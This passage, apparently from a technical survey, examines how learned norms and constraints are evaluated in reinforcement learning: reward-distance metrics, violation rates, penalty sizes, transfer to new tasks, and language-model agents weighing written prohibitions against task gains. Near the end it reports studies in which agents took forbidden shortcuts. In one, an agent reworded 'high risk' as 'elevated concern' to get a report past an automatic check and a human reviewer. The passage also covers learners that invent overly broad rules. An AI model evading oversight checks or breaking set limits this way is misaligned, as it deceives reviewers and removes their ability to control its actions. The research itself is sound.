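The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which Wulfe and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes shaping differently from EPIC. EPIC averages over pairs of states drawn independently, including many that no single move could connect. DARD instead draws the next state from the environment's transition probabilities, so its averages depend more on moves that an agent could make. Like EPIC, it then computes a Pearson distance. In the example with 101 actions, every move leads back to the same state, so DARD gives the same distances as EPIC.

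Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that impossible transitions can still affect DARD and that DARD has no proven regret bound. They also criticise EPIC's bound for measuring regret against the size of the reward function. They argue that the reward an agent loses should be measured against the range in reward between the best and worst policies.

Their alternative is a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. A STARC metric removes shaping and any differences that don't affect the expected reward of an action, divides each reward function by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For every STARC metric d there are positive constants L and U such that, when R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the learned one,

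L · range · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · range · d,

where "range" is the difference in expected return between the best and worst policies under R₁. Worst-case regret is the most true reward an agent could lose by switching to a policy that R₂ rates at least as highly. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small relative loss.

A large penalty, however, also makes the range large. In the 101-action example with a penalty of 1,000, the range is 1,001 points, so choosing the worst permitted action instead of the best loses 2 points, or 0.2% of the range. With a penalty of 15, the same mistake would lose 12.5%. The guarantee still holds as the penalty standing in for a prohibition grows, but it allows larger errors about the task for the same distance.

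With the usual Euclidean measure of size and distance, and a random policy as the reference for removing shaping, STARC gives exactly twice the EPIC distance for every pair in the example. Using absolute values instead of squares reduces the penalty's dominance. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distances are then 0.025 between penalties of 1,000 and 100,000, 0.60 between 15 and 1,000, and 0.05 for the reversed task. The order is unchanged, and the reversed task still looks much less serious than C's smaller penalty. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC metrics agree up to constant factors in a given environment, so the distance for the reversed pair must shrink to zero under every one of them as the penalty grows.

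STARC predicted regret better than its predecessors in the main experiment, which compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for the Euclidean version of STARC and 0.873 for the version with absolute values. The rewards were also random, so these figures are weak evidence about rewards in which one penalty is far larger than everything else.

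STARC does better on coverage, at least in small environments. There, an evaluator can compute it exactly with equal weight on every transition, so every possible forbidden act counts toward the score. EPIC can do the same if the evaluator chooses uniform coverage. In large environments, STARC also relies on sampling, which may miss rare violations. Sampling also adds noise. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked a set of increasingly different rewards in the expected order.

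One could avoid the stand-in by deleting the forbidden action from the environment, as a hard constraint does, and comparing the rewards for the remaining actions. In the example this leaves 100 actions, and STARC correctly detects a reversed task. But the learned value of the forbidden action no longer affects the distance. Penalties of 15 and 1,000 are at distance zero from each other, and a reward that gives the agent 1,000 points for breaking the norm is at distance zero from both.

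Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) address missing transitions in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They note that a grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions if some action could connect every pair of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC and DARD need rewards for many transitions that such an agent never produces. The paper's own measure, Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages to the step that removes shaping, so that it copes better with a sparse and uneven sample. They also object that STARC requires estimating the long-run value of a policy, which can take about as much computation as the training that reward distances are supposed to avoid.

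In the paper's experiments, SRRD was better than earlier distances at recognising which rewards came from the same agent, which is useful for classifying behaviour. SRRD doesn't recover a missing norm, because it treats the reward of any transition outside the sample as undefined. If no sampled delivery enters the ward, the comparison includes neither B's 1,000 points nor C's 15. The extra averages are meant to remove shaping. The 101-action example has no shaping beyond a constant, so the averages don't stop a penalty from dominating the variance.

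## What do violation rates and task returns reveal, and how should they be combined?

An evaluator can judge a learned norm by the behaviour it produces instead of comparing reward functions. She gives the norm to an optimiser, runs the resulting agent on test tasks, and records how often it breaks the true norm and how much task reward it earns. This works whatever form the learned norm takes, but she has to know the true norm, so researchers usually test agents on norms they have written themselves.

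Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up such a test for four learning methods. They added position limits to five simulated robots, and speed and distance limits to a driving task based on recordings of traffic on German motorways. They gave these limits to expert agents during training, and the four methods had to learn them from the experts' runs. The recorded drivers could not serve as experts, because nobody knows exactly which constraints they were obeying.

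The benchmark reports a violation rate, which is the probability that an agent breaks the true limit at some point in a run, and a feasible reward, which is what the agent earns before its first violation. A caption in the same paper instead describes feasible reward as the reward from runs without any violation. A run in which the agent first breaks the limit on its last step counts almost fully under the first definition but not at all under the second.

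Violation rate and task return are both necessary, because a robot can have a violation rate of zero by never leaving its charging dock and may well have the highest return if it ignores the norm.

### Norm, optimiser and test tasks

A behavioural score depends on the learned norm, the optimiser and the test tasks. The optimiser's effect is easiest to see when agents are given the correct norm and don't have to learn it. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six tasks on the video game Doom and gave the safety methods they tested the true cost of each violation. In one task, the agent fires rockets at hostile targets and incurs a cost for each bystander it kills. Two methods, PPOLag and PPOPID, try to keep the average cost within a set limit by adjusting the weight on costs during training. On the easiest level of this task, PPOLag earned a reward of 29.1 with an average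 cost of 5.6, and PPOPID earned 43.3 with a cost of 5.0. Both agents had the same correct norm, but an evaluator who assumed that each had learned its own would wrongly conclude that PPOPID's was better.

To separate the two influences, researchers can give the same agent the true norm and test it again. Li and colleagues did this in NormGym, whose 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a language model cannot recall them from its training. GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the norm, and in 90.7% when it was told the norm. Of the 56-point shortfall from 100%, about 47 points therefore came from not knowing the norm and 9 from other failures. The motorway benchmark also includes agents trained on the true limits, but some learners did better than these agents in the easier environments, so a reference agent isn't always an upper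 bound.

The choice of test tasks can change the ranking. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in NormGym, at 55.3%. But on the norms for sharing seats, doors and other resources, it scored 30.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol could have ranked first on a benchmark with more norms of that kind.

The tasks must also give the agent a reason to break the norm. Li and colleagues built every test episode so that the shortest path broke the norm. A planner that didn't know the norms completed every task and broke the norm every time. Compliance in such a test is evidence that an agent will give up a gain of that size to follow the norm, but not that it would give up a larger one.

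### Few violations and poor driving

The motorway results show how far the violation rate and the reward can diverge. Each entry gives the violation rate over 100 runs, followed by the average feasible reward.

| Method | Speed limit | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14%, −19.3 | 19%, −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33%, −0.3 | 33%, 3.8 |
| MECL | 31%, 1.0 | 41%, 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24%, −0.9 | 31%, 4.6 |

GACL had the fewest violations under both limits and by far the lowest reward. It adds the logarithm of each action's learned feasibility to the reward, which is in effect a penalty with no upper limit. The other three methods pass their learned constraint to an optimiser designed for budgets. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce a much worse controller. But GACL differs from the other methods in both how it learns and how it optimises, so the comparison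 doesn't show whether it also learned a worse constraint.

A low violation rate may also mean that the learner has banned too much. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the robots' movements, some methods learned stricter constraints and their violation rates fell. The violation rate counts only breaches of true rules, so an invented rule can lower it by keeping the agent away from anything risky. Evaluators can detect the invented rule only if it interferes with the test tasks and lowers the return.

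### The same tasks under soft and hard rules

HASARD has a soft and a hard version of each task. In the soft version of Volcanic Venture, an agent that steps on lava loses one point of health per time step but can continue. In the hard version, touching lava ends the episode. The next table gives the average rewards on the easiest level for PPOLag and for PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs.

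| Task | PPO, soft | PPO, hard | PPOLag, soft | PPOLag, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.68 | 13.97 | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.64 | 15.47 | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.78 | 18.09 | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.61 | 10.12 | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.42 | 38.40 | 147.24 | 194.4 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.67 | 3.73 | 21.49 | 0.03 |

Under the hard rules, PPOLag's average cost was below 1 in five of the six tasks, but in four of those five it earned almost no reward. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of exploring, which taught the agent to be overly cautious. The exception was Precipice Plunge, where PPOLag learned to climb to the bottom of a cave without falling and earned more reward than it had under the soft rules. If they were judged only by violations, the agent that climbed down and the overly cautious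 agents would all look successful.

The hard version also changes how much an agent can gain by breaking the rule. In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and should not carry more than a set weight. An overloaded agent slows down in the soft version, but drops everything it has collected in the hard one. PPO's average cost was 109.3 under the soft rules and 0.70 under the hard rules. Each breach costs 10 under the hard rules, so PPO overloaded itself only about once in 14 episodes. PPO receives no information about costs, so it had not learned a norm. It rarely overloaded itself because doing so no longer increased its reward.

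Researchers who want to test a prohibition should therefore keep the environment the same and change only the norm. The later survey by Liu and colleagues allows this because it defines a hard constraint as a budget set at the lowest possible cost, which doesn't require ending the episode. In Armament Burden, such a test would let an overloaded agent continue, just as a robot in a real hospital can carry on after cutting through the ward.

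### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to subtract one from the other:

score = R − w·v,

where R is the average task return, v is the violation rate and w is a weight that the evaluator chooses. Suppose one agent has a return of 0.95 and violates the norm in 1% of episodes, while another has a return of 0.80 and never violates it. The first agent scores 0.95 − 0.01w, so it stays ahead until w reaches 15. An evaluator who wants the compliant agent to win must count one violation as worse than losing the maximum return, 1, in 15 episodes.

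The weight she needs depends on how rarely the first agent violates the norm:

| Violation rate of the first agent | Weight at which the two agents tie |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 150 |
| 0.01% | 1,500 |

If an evaluator combines return and violation rate in a weighted sum, then for any weight she fixes in advance, some agent with a higher return and a low enough violation rate will score higher than the compliant one. The weighted sum has this limitation because it penalizes violations by a finite amount, as does any finite penalty used in place of a prohibition.

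The combined score can also favour the wrong learner. Suppose the hospital evaluator measures return in points per delivery and sets w at 15 points per entry into the ward. This weight equals learner C's penalty, so her score is exactly what C's robot tries to maximise, and no robot can score higher. If every test delivery offers a shortcut through the ward worth 20 points, C's robot takes it and scores 5 points more per delivery than A's robot, which follows the true norm.

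On the motorway, GACL would come first in a weighted sum only if the penalty for each run with a violation were more than about 180 points. VICRL's average feasible reward under the distance limit was 4.6, so that penalty would equal the reward from about 40 successful runs. The sum would also partly count violations twice, since feasible reward already excludes everything an agent earns after its first violation.

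The same weight can have different effects in different tasks. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOCost, an agent that multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from its reward during training. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the average cost from 399 to 2.3 in Precipice Plunge, but only from 33 to 25 in Collateral Damage. Raising it to 2 hardly changed the reward in Precipice Plunge, but cut it from 18.3 to zero in Remedy Rush. They conclude that tuning the weight can produce many trade-offs but cannot guarantee that the agent meets a given budget. They applied these weights in training, but an evaluator who adds up scores across tasks faces the same problem of scale.

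### Gates

NormGym's main measure, joint success, gives no credit for an episode that contains a violation. Li and colleagues also report task success, which gives half credit for each of an episode's two goals, whether or not the agent complied with the norms. On the layouts where it had learned the norms, Opus 5 scored 95.7% on task success and 55.3% on joint success.

The gap between these figures is mostly due to violations. The test had 150 episodes on those layouts, so Opus 5 reached 287 of 300 goals and had 83 joint successes. It completed between 137 and 143 episodes, depending on how the 13 missed goals were distributed. In 54 to 60 episodes (36% to 40% of all episodes), it finished the task but broke the norm.

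A gate seems stricter than a weighted sum, but over many episodes it can be more lenient. If each episode either succeeds or fails, then

gate score = share completed − share completed with a violation.

This is a weighted sum with a weight of 1. Suppose the two agents in the earlier example complete 95% and 80% of episodes, and the first violates the norm in 1% of episodes, all of which it completes. The gate gives them 0.94 and 0.80. The first agent would stay ahead until it broke the norm in 15% of all episodes, because a violation removes at most the credit for the episode in which it happens.

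The gate also gives an episode with one violation the same score as an episode with many. For example, one agent might receive one sanction in every episode, while another receives none in half its episodes and 40 in each of the rest. If both complete every task, their joint success rates are 0% and 50%, respectively. NormGym's environment reward subtracts a penalty for every sanction, so by that measure the first agent does far better, averaging one sanction per episode against 20. An agent trained to maximise joint success would have no reason to comply after its first violation in an episode.

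This loss of information would be severe on HASARD's soft tasks. In Remedy Rush, where the agent should collect health items and avoid poison, PPOPID collected an average of 4.9 harmful items per episode and PPO collected 52.4. Both agents probably collected at least one harmful item in almost every episode. A gate would then give both a score close to zero, although PPO collected more than ten times as many harmful items as PPOPID.

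Finally, a gate gives the same zero to an agent that obeys the norm but fails the task as to one that breaks the norm. NormGym includes DQN agents, which learn by trial and error with penalties for sanctions and collisions. One version had a joint success rate of 8.0% (12 of 150 episodes). But it completed the task in at most 16 episodes, so it complied in at least three-quarters of those, compared with about 60% for Opus 5. Without the penalties, the same kind of network completed every task. The penalized agent's low joint score therefore mostly reflects a failure to do the task under penalties.

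An evaluator could use a stricter gate that fails an agent for any violation during the test. In the example, this would rank the compliant agent first if the test was long enough to catch the other one. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the number of episodes. An agent that violates the norm in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 independent episodes, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a test of 1,000.

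### Reporting the two numbers separately

Researchers who learn hard and weighted rules together face the same difficulty, and some report two numbers. *Learning MAX-SAT from Contextual Examples for Combinatorial Optimisation* (Kumar, Kolb and colleagues, 2022) studies problems such as staff rosters. In a MAX-SAT (maximum satisfiability) model, a solution must satisfy every hard clause and should satisfy soft clauses with as much total weight as possible. For example, a hospital might require a nurse on every shift and prefer to schedule as few shifts as possible.

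The learner receives rosters labelled good or bad, along with the circumstances behind them, such as a nurse's absence. A bad label can mean either that the roster broke a hard rule or that it was merely worse than another, so the learner has to learn the hard rules and the weights together.

To measure the quality of a learned model, Kumar and colleagues define regret as the value lost by using its solution instead of the best one. If the solution breaks a hard rule, the regret is a constant, r_max. They prove that

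average regret ≤ (W + r_max) · L / (η · N),

where W is the total size of the true weights and L is the rate at which the model misclassifies examples. N is the number of solutions that the model considers best, and η is the probability of the rarest possible example. A finite r_max is reasonable when a mistake has a price. If a roster calls in one nurse too many, the regret is roughly her pay. When a mistake violates a safety or social requirement, r_max may be infinite, and the authors acknowledge that the bound then guarantees nothing.

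In their experiments, they avoid choosing r_max by reporting infeasibility, the share of the model's best solutions that break a true hard rule, and calculating regret only for solutions that break none. They advise readers to consider the two figures together. In one comparison, two programs had similar regret, 9.4% for one based on an exact solver and 7.3% for one based on local search, but 50.1% of the first program's solutions broke a hard rule, against 21.0% of the second's.

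Reporting violations and returns separately can still mislead if one of the figures leaves out the failures. Each program's regret covers only its own feasible solutions, so the two regrets may cover different cases. A program could lower its regret by breaking hard rules in the difficult cases, since those cases would then be excluded. Feasible reward has the same weakness if it covers only runs without violations. An evaluator can avoid this by also reporting the return over all episodes.

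When one agent has the higher return and another has fewer violations, reporting the two numbers separately doesn't settle which agent is better. But it lets readers apply their own weight to violations or rule out every agent that breaks the norm, and they cannot recover the two numbers from a combined score.

### What zero violations can prove

A violation rate of 0% is an estimate from a limited number of trials. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

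p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Trials without a violation | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

In one of the simulated robot tasks in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, VICRL had a violation rate of 2% and three other methods had 0%, over 100 runs each. If the runs were independent, two violations in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 6%, and no violations with a true rate of up to 3%. The results are therefore only weak evidence that VICRL was less safe than the other three.

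A large weight magnifies the effect of uncertainty about the violation rate. With w = 15, the agent with a return of 0.80 and no violations in 100 trials scores 0.80, but if its true violation rate were about 3%, it would score only about 0.36. This uncertainty in the score is larger than the difference in return that the weight was meant to settle. To reduce it to 0.01, the evaluator would need about 4,500 trials without a violation.

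Repeated runs of one trained agent provide evidence about that agent, but much less about the method that trained it. If researchers train five agents from different random starting points and none of them ever violates the norm, up to 45% of the agents that the method produces could still be violators. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. For example, three thousand deliveries without a violation, each with 10 points at stake, would not have revealed that C's robot enters the ward when 20 points are at stake.

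No number of trials can prove that a violation rate is exactly zero. For learner A, the evaluator can instead inspect the program and confirm that it removes every move into the ward from the robot's options. This proves that the robot will never choose to enter, but she would still need trials to find out how often a swinging door pushes it in.

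## When do learners with nearly equal scores behave differently at high stakes?

The three hospital learners behave differently once the shortcut through the ward is worth more than it was in the recorded deliveries. The table shows what a robot that optimises exactly chooses when a single move leads into the ward.

| Gain from the shortcut | A: never enter | B: penalty of 1,000 | C: penalty of 15 |
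|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | goes round | goes round | goes round |
| 50 | goes round | goes round | enters |
| 2,000 | goes round | enters | enters |

A robot enters when the gain g is above its break-even stake. Two learners with break-even stakes b₁ and b₂, where b₁ is the lower, therefore act differently only if

b₁ < g < b₂.

The difference between their violation rates is the share of test deliveries whose gains fall in that range. If every gain in a test is below the lowest break-even stake, all the learners get the same score, which doesn't show how they would behave when gains are larger. Learners that differ can also get the same score when the stakes are very high. In a test where every shortcut is worth 2,000 points, B and C both enter every time, although B's robot would refuse any gain below 1,000.

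High-stakes deliveries may be so rare that an ordinary test misses them. Suppose the shortcut is worth 10 points in 99% of deliveries, 50 points in 0.9% and 2,000 points in 0.1%. In the long run, A's robot never enters the ward, B's enters in 0.1% of deliveries and C's in 1%. But a random test of 100 deliveries has a 90% chance of containing no 2,000-point shortcut, the only kind that distinguishes B from A. An evaluator who sets the stakes can tell all three robots apart with just two deliveries, one with a 50-point shortcut and one with a 2,000-point shortcut.

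The rare violations also raise the task return. B's robot averages 2 more points per delivery than A's, and C's averages 2.45 more. Most or all of the gain comes from the one delivery in a thousand.

### When a learned penalty moves to a new task

Researchers have seldom raised the stakes step by step in this way. More often, they learn a constraint from one task and apply it in another, which can change what an agent gains by breaking the constraint even if the rewards stay the same size. If the hospital sends the robot to a room on the far side of the ward, the detour may score 40 points less than the shortcut, instead of 10 points less. C's robot will then go through the ward, although a delivery is worth no more than before.

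In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) study demonstrators who share a set of budget constraints but pursue different rewards unknown to the learner. Their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), describes each demonstrated policy by how often it produces certain features, such as speeding, and assumes every cost is a weighted sum of these features. Any mixture of safe policies then stays within the same budgets. For example, if one nurse enters the ward on 2% of her deliveries and another never does, a robot that copies each half the time enters it on 1% of its deliveries.

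CoCoRL therefore limits the agent to feature frequencies that some mixture of the demonstrations could produce, and looks for the policy with the highest new reward within those limits. The limits don't depend on the reward, so if entering the ward is one of the features and no demonstrator ever did it, the robot will not enter, whether the reward is 10 points or 2,000.

Inverse reinforcement learning could instead express the same norm as a penalty in the reward. Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions about why this can fail. Both proofs use an agent with one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent may take each action at most half the time, so the only permitted policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability.

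According to Proposition 1, a learned reward can make unsafe behaviour optimal even in the original task. The random policy is optimal only if both actions have the same reward. But then always choosing a₁ is also optimal, and that policy exceeds the budget.

Proposition 2 concerns a penalty that two tasks share. Let p₁ and p₂ be the penalties on the two actions. Suppose that both actions earn 1 in task X, while in task Y a₁ earns 0 and a₂ earns 1. Random choice is optimal only if the actions are equally good after the penalties, which requires

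- p₂ = p₁ in task X
- p₂ = p₁ + 1 in task Y.

No pair of penalties meets both conditions, even if the learner knows both rewards exactly.

These proofs depend on budgets that force the agent to randomise, so they don't show that a large penalty fails to enforce a prohibition. If the norm instead bans a₁ outright and every reward lies between 0 and 1, breaking it can gain at most 1, so any penalty above 1 keeps an optimal agent away from a₁. In longer tasks without randomness, the threshold of Massiani and colleagues has the same effect if the designer calculates it from the limits on the reward and the dynamics stay the same. A fixed penalty stops being enough only when rewards exceed those limits.

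Lindner and colleagues built grids of 10 by 10 cells, with 20 goals and four budgets limiting how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. They tested the learned constraints on the original task, on new goals, and in a grid where every move succeeded. For that last test, the constraints had been learned in a grid where the agent made a random move 20% of the time. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe. Lindner and colleagues report that none of their three penalty learners produced safe policies, even though one of them knew the demonstrators' rewards. However, their appendix shows that on the original task, two of the three became safe with enough demonstrations but earned less than the best safe policy.

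The driving test took place at a simulated crossroads. The budgets allowed speeding in 20% of steps, driving too close to another car in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and collisions in 5%, so even collisions were not prohibited. The demonstrators turned left or right, but the new task rewarded going straight. Across five random seeds, CoCoRL kept violations low, and it earned high returns once it had about 200 demonstrations. Some of its safe results came from a default controller that stops before the junction and earns nothing. CoCoRL switched to this controller when its optimiser found no policy within the limits.

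The penalty learner usually avoided crashes, which also lower the task reward, but ignored the limits on speed and distance, which conflict with the reward. Its violations increased substantially when the researchers carried the learned penalty over to a new reward. Lindner and colleagues think this is probably because "the magnitude of the constraint penalty is no longer correct". C's robot fails in the same way at 50 points, so the explanation is plausible. But they changed the whole task, not just the gain, so the penalty may also have been on the wrong behaviour. Testing the learned penalty at several sizes in the new task would have shown whether size was the problem.

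### Carrying over the constraint but not its weight

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, avoid the difficulty in Proposition 2 by rescaling the learned constraint for each task. Their learner returns a cost function c, which identifies what to avoid, and the program recalculates the penalty weight λ whenever the reward changes. Training starts with λ = 0. After each round, the program adds to λ an amount proportional to

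J(π, c) − δ,

where J(π, c) is the expected total cost of the current policy π and δ is the limit. The weight keeps rising as long as the agent exceeds the limit, and it never falls below zero. In the two-action example, a cost of 1 on a₂ is enough for both tasks if its weight is 0 in task X and 1 in task Y. Random choice is still not the only optimal policy, so the difficulty in Proposition 1 remains. The program deals with it by returning an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

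The same procedure would change the result in the hospital. Suppose the evaluator takes from C only that entering the ward is penalized, and sets the limit to zero. The program raises λ past 50 for a 50-point shortcut and past 2,000 for a 2,000-point one, so C's robot, like B's, goes around the ward in both cases. The learners differ at high stakes only if the evaluator also uses the size of C's penalty. But the evaluator added the zero limit, which was not in C's output, and the new robot would be too strict if the hospital's true norm were a modest penalty.

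Kim and colleagues tested their method in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot could walk through walls at a cost of 1 per step. The learner received expert runs for ten tasks and never interacted with the true maze. Within one round of learning, the trained agents matched the experts' reward and violations across the tasks, and later rounds recovered approximately the whole maze. These results come from three random seeds. Because the learner trained on all ten tasks, the test shows that one constraint can serve many tasks but not that it works in a new one.

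In their theoretical analysis of new tasks, Kim and colleagues find that identifying a constraint exactly requires as many suitably different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 500 for a grid of 100 cells with five actions. With fewer tasks, they can bound the average excess violation, provided that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. But that average can be small even if the agent always breaks the norm in one task out of a thousand. This could happen when an unusual reward draws the agent to a place that no training task had made attractive.

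### Rules learned too broadly

Two learners can also score equally on the original task and then differ on a new one, even if neither breaks the norm. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards. Their method, ICRL, did no better on this task than GC, which adds a penalty to the reward as GACL did in the motorway tests.

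They then transferred the learned constraints to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simpler robot that earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so the new reward strongly encouraged violations. Over five random seeds, agents with ICRL's constraint performed as well as the expert on both robots. Agents with GC's constraint committed no violations, but they earned less than an agent trained without any constraint, even though the test ended each run at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that GC's constraint banned too many states and actions.

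C's robot enters a forbidden place when the gain is high, whereas GC's robot needlessly stays out of permitted places at ordinary gains.

A learner is likely to infer overly broad rules from demonstrations of a single task, because the demonstrations don't show whether the expert avoided a place or had no reason to go there. When Kim and colleagues trained a network on one of their ten maze tasks, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their answers didn't help. Only a single network trained on all ten tasks together recovered the maze.

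Kim and colleagues criticise CoCoRL for a related reason. It treats all behaviour outside the mixtures of demonstrations as unsafe, so it may perform very poorly in a new task. The crossroads test avoided this problem because Lindner and colleagues limited the features to speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. This gave the learner advance information about which kinds of behaviour a norm might restrict. Every demonstrator turned left or right, so a "went straight" feature would have had a frequency of zero in every demonstration, and CoCoRL would in effect have banned the new task of going straight. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that using all the features would require more numerous and more varied demonstrations.

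A learned constraint may also contain part of the old task's reward. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) introduces transferable constraint learning (TCL) to prevent this. TCL searches for the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, and treats the rest of the inferred reward as the constraint. Like Kim and colleagues' method, it recalculates the penalty weight for each new task.

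In the main test, a simulated robot carried an object on a tray and had to keep it within 15 degrees of upright. The learners trained on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The 6,000 test runs used three types of object, and half of the runs had random start and goal positions. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs, and with two new objects it beat the next best method, ICRL, by as much as 72%. ICRL and two other methods performed similarly when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with the new objects. TCL also had the lowest violation rate in 100 tests of following a wall and 100 of wiping a curved surface.

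A further test supports Jang and colleagues' explanation. In 100 simple reaching tasks, the other methods' learned constraints correlated strongly with the task reward, while TCL's was almost uncorrelated with it. The tray test doesn't show what any of these learners would do for a larger gain, because the new objects changed the physics and not the reward.

### Language models with more to gain from breaking a rule

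Tests of language-model agents can change the incentive while keeping a written prohibition in place. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) do this in *Instrumental Choices* with seven computing tasks that an office assistant might receive. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance approval that the policy requires.

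Ten models attempted eight versions of every task three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two models accounted for 57 of those. Describing success as critical while still forbidding the shortcut had little effect. Blocking the official route while still forbidding the shortcut raised the shortcut rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more shortcuts in that version's 210 runs. Since the whole study contained only 86 shortcuts, the models must still have avoided the shortcut in more than 70% of the blocked runs.

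The definition of stakes helps to explain why the two changes had such different effects. Let V be the value of finishing the task, p the probability that the official route works, and k₀ and k₁ the effort that the official route and the shortcut require. If the shortcut always works, the gain from taking it is

(1 − p)V + k₀ − k₁.

When the official route is certain to work, the gain from breaking the rule doesn't depend on V, the value of the task. Describing the task as critical then makes finishing it more valuable but doesn't raise the stakes, because the agent can finish without breaking the rule. When the official route is blocked, the best permitted course is to give up, so the gain from breaking the rule is V − k₁, which is nearly all of V. The most demanding test of a prohibition would combine a blocked route with a critical task, but none of the eight versions does.

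We would expect the blocked-route result if some models weigh the policy against the value of finishing. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues record only which action a model took and don't infer its reasons. A pooled rate also hides differences between models, since a few with low break-even stakes could account for most of the violations.

Measuring a break-even stake requires a gain in known units, and a sentence in a prompt doesn't provide one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) sets three conditions for a real incentive: whoever offers it must control its size and let the agent observe it before acting, the incentive must depend on a verified result, and it must affect the agent's options or payoff when the agent decides. A promise such as "you will be rewarded" meets none of these conditions, although it may still influence a model.

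*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares, across six tasks, incentives built into the reward structure with incentives that the prompt merely states. Models responded between 2.3 and 18 times as strongly to the first kind. The study measured manipulation rather than obedience to a fixed prohibition, but its result suggests that a test which only describes higher stakes may not raise them for the model.

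The wording of an incentive can also change behaviour when its size stays the same. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that behaved worse when given a vague incentive, such as a statement that throughput measures performance, than when explicitly ordered to achieve the result. One agent got a report past an automatic check by replacing "high risk" with "elevated concern" and leaving out terms that a human reviewer would search for. One suggested explanation is that an explicit order often makes the conflict with the constraint obvious enough for the model to refuse. If so, the violation depends on whether the model notices the rule, and a larger penalty for breaking it would make no difference.

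### When no permitted option remains

In the blocked version of *Instrumental Choices*, a model could still comply by stopping without finishing. Sometimes stopping also breaks the norm. Suppose the hospital extends the isolation ward to include the corridor where the robot is standing, and the norm forbids every step spent inside. Waiting then violates the norm, as does any move that doesn't take the robot out at once.

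If A's rule removes every violating action, the robot may have no actions left. B's and C's penalties give the robot a reason to leave quickly, because each extra step loses reward. A's robot needs a fallback that the learned norm doesn't supply. CoCoRL's default of stopping is safe before a junction, but here it would keep the robot in the ward. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost is a better fallback for logical rules, since a planner can still choose the route with the fewest violating steps.

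The three robots might therefore behave differently in the corridor even if the delivery were worth nothing. A violation on the way out is no evidence of a robot's break-even stakes, because no robot in that position could have complied.

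## Should the correct answer itself be an absolute prohibition?

A robot outside the ward can always obey the norm, but someone may die if it does. Suppose the robot is carrying blood for a patient who is bleeding to death on the far side, and going around the ward would take too long. The hospital's rewards make the shortcut worth 2,000 points. Learner A's robot goes around and the patient dies, while B's and C's robots go through the ward. If the true norm is "never enter", only A's robot acts correctly.

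Before scoring these choices, the evaluator must decide what the hospital's norm requires when so much is at stake. An absolute norm would forbid entry whatever the gain. A threshold norm would forbid it until the gain reached some very high level, after which the correct choice would depend on the consequences. Under a graded norm, even a small gain would count against the penalty for entry. The table shows the correct choice under each norm, with a threshold of 500 points and a graded penalty of 30.

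| Gain from the shortcut | Absolute norm | Threshold of 500 | Graded penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | go round | go round | go round |
| 50 | go round | go round | enter |
| 2,000 | go round | enter | enter |

At these three gains, A makes every choice correctly under the absolute norm, B (penalty 1,000) does so under the threshold norm, and C (penalty 15) does so under the graded norm. A ranks first and C last if the norm is absolute, and the order reverses if it is graded. The evaluator needs high stakes to tell the learners apart, but people also disagree most about the correct answer when the stakes are high.

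### The case for absolute priority

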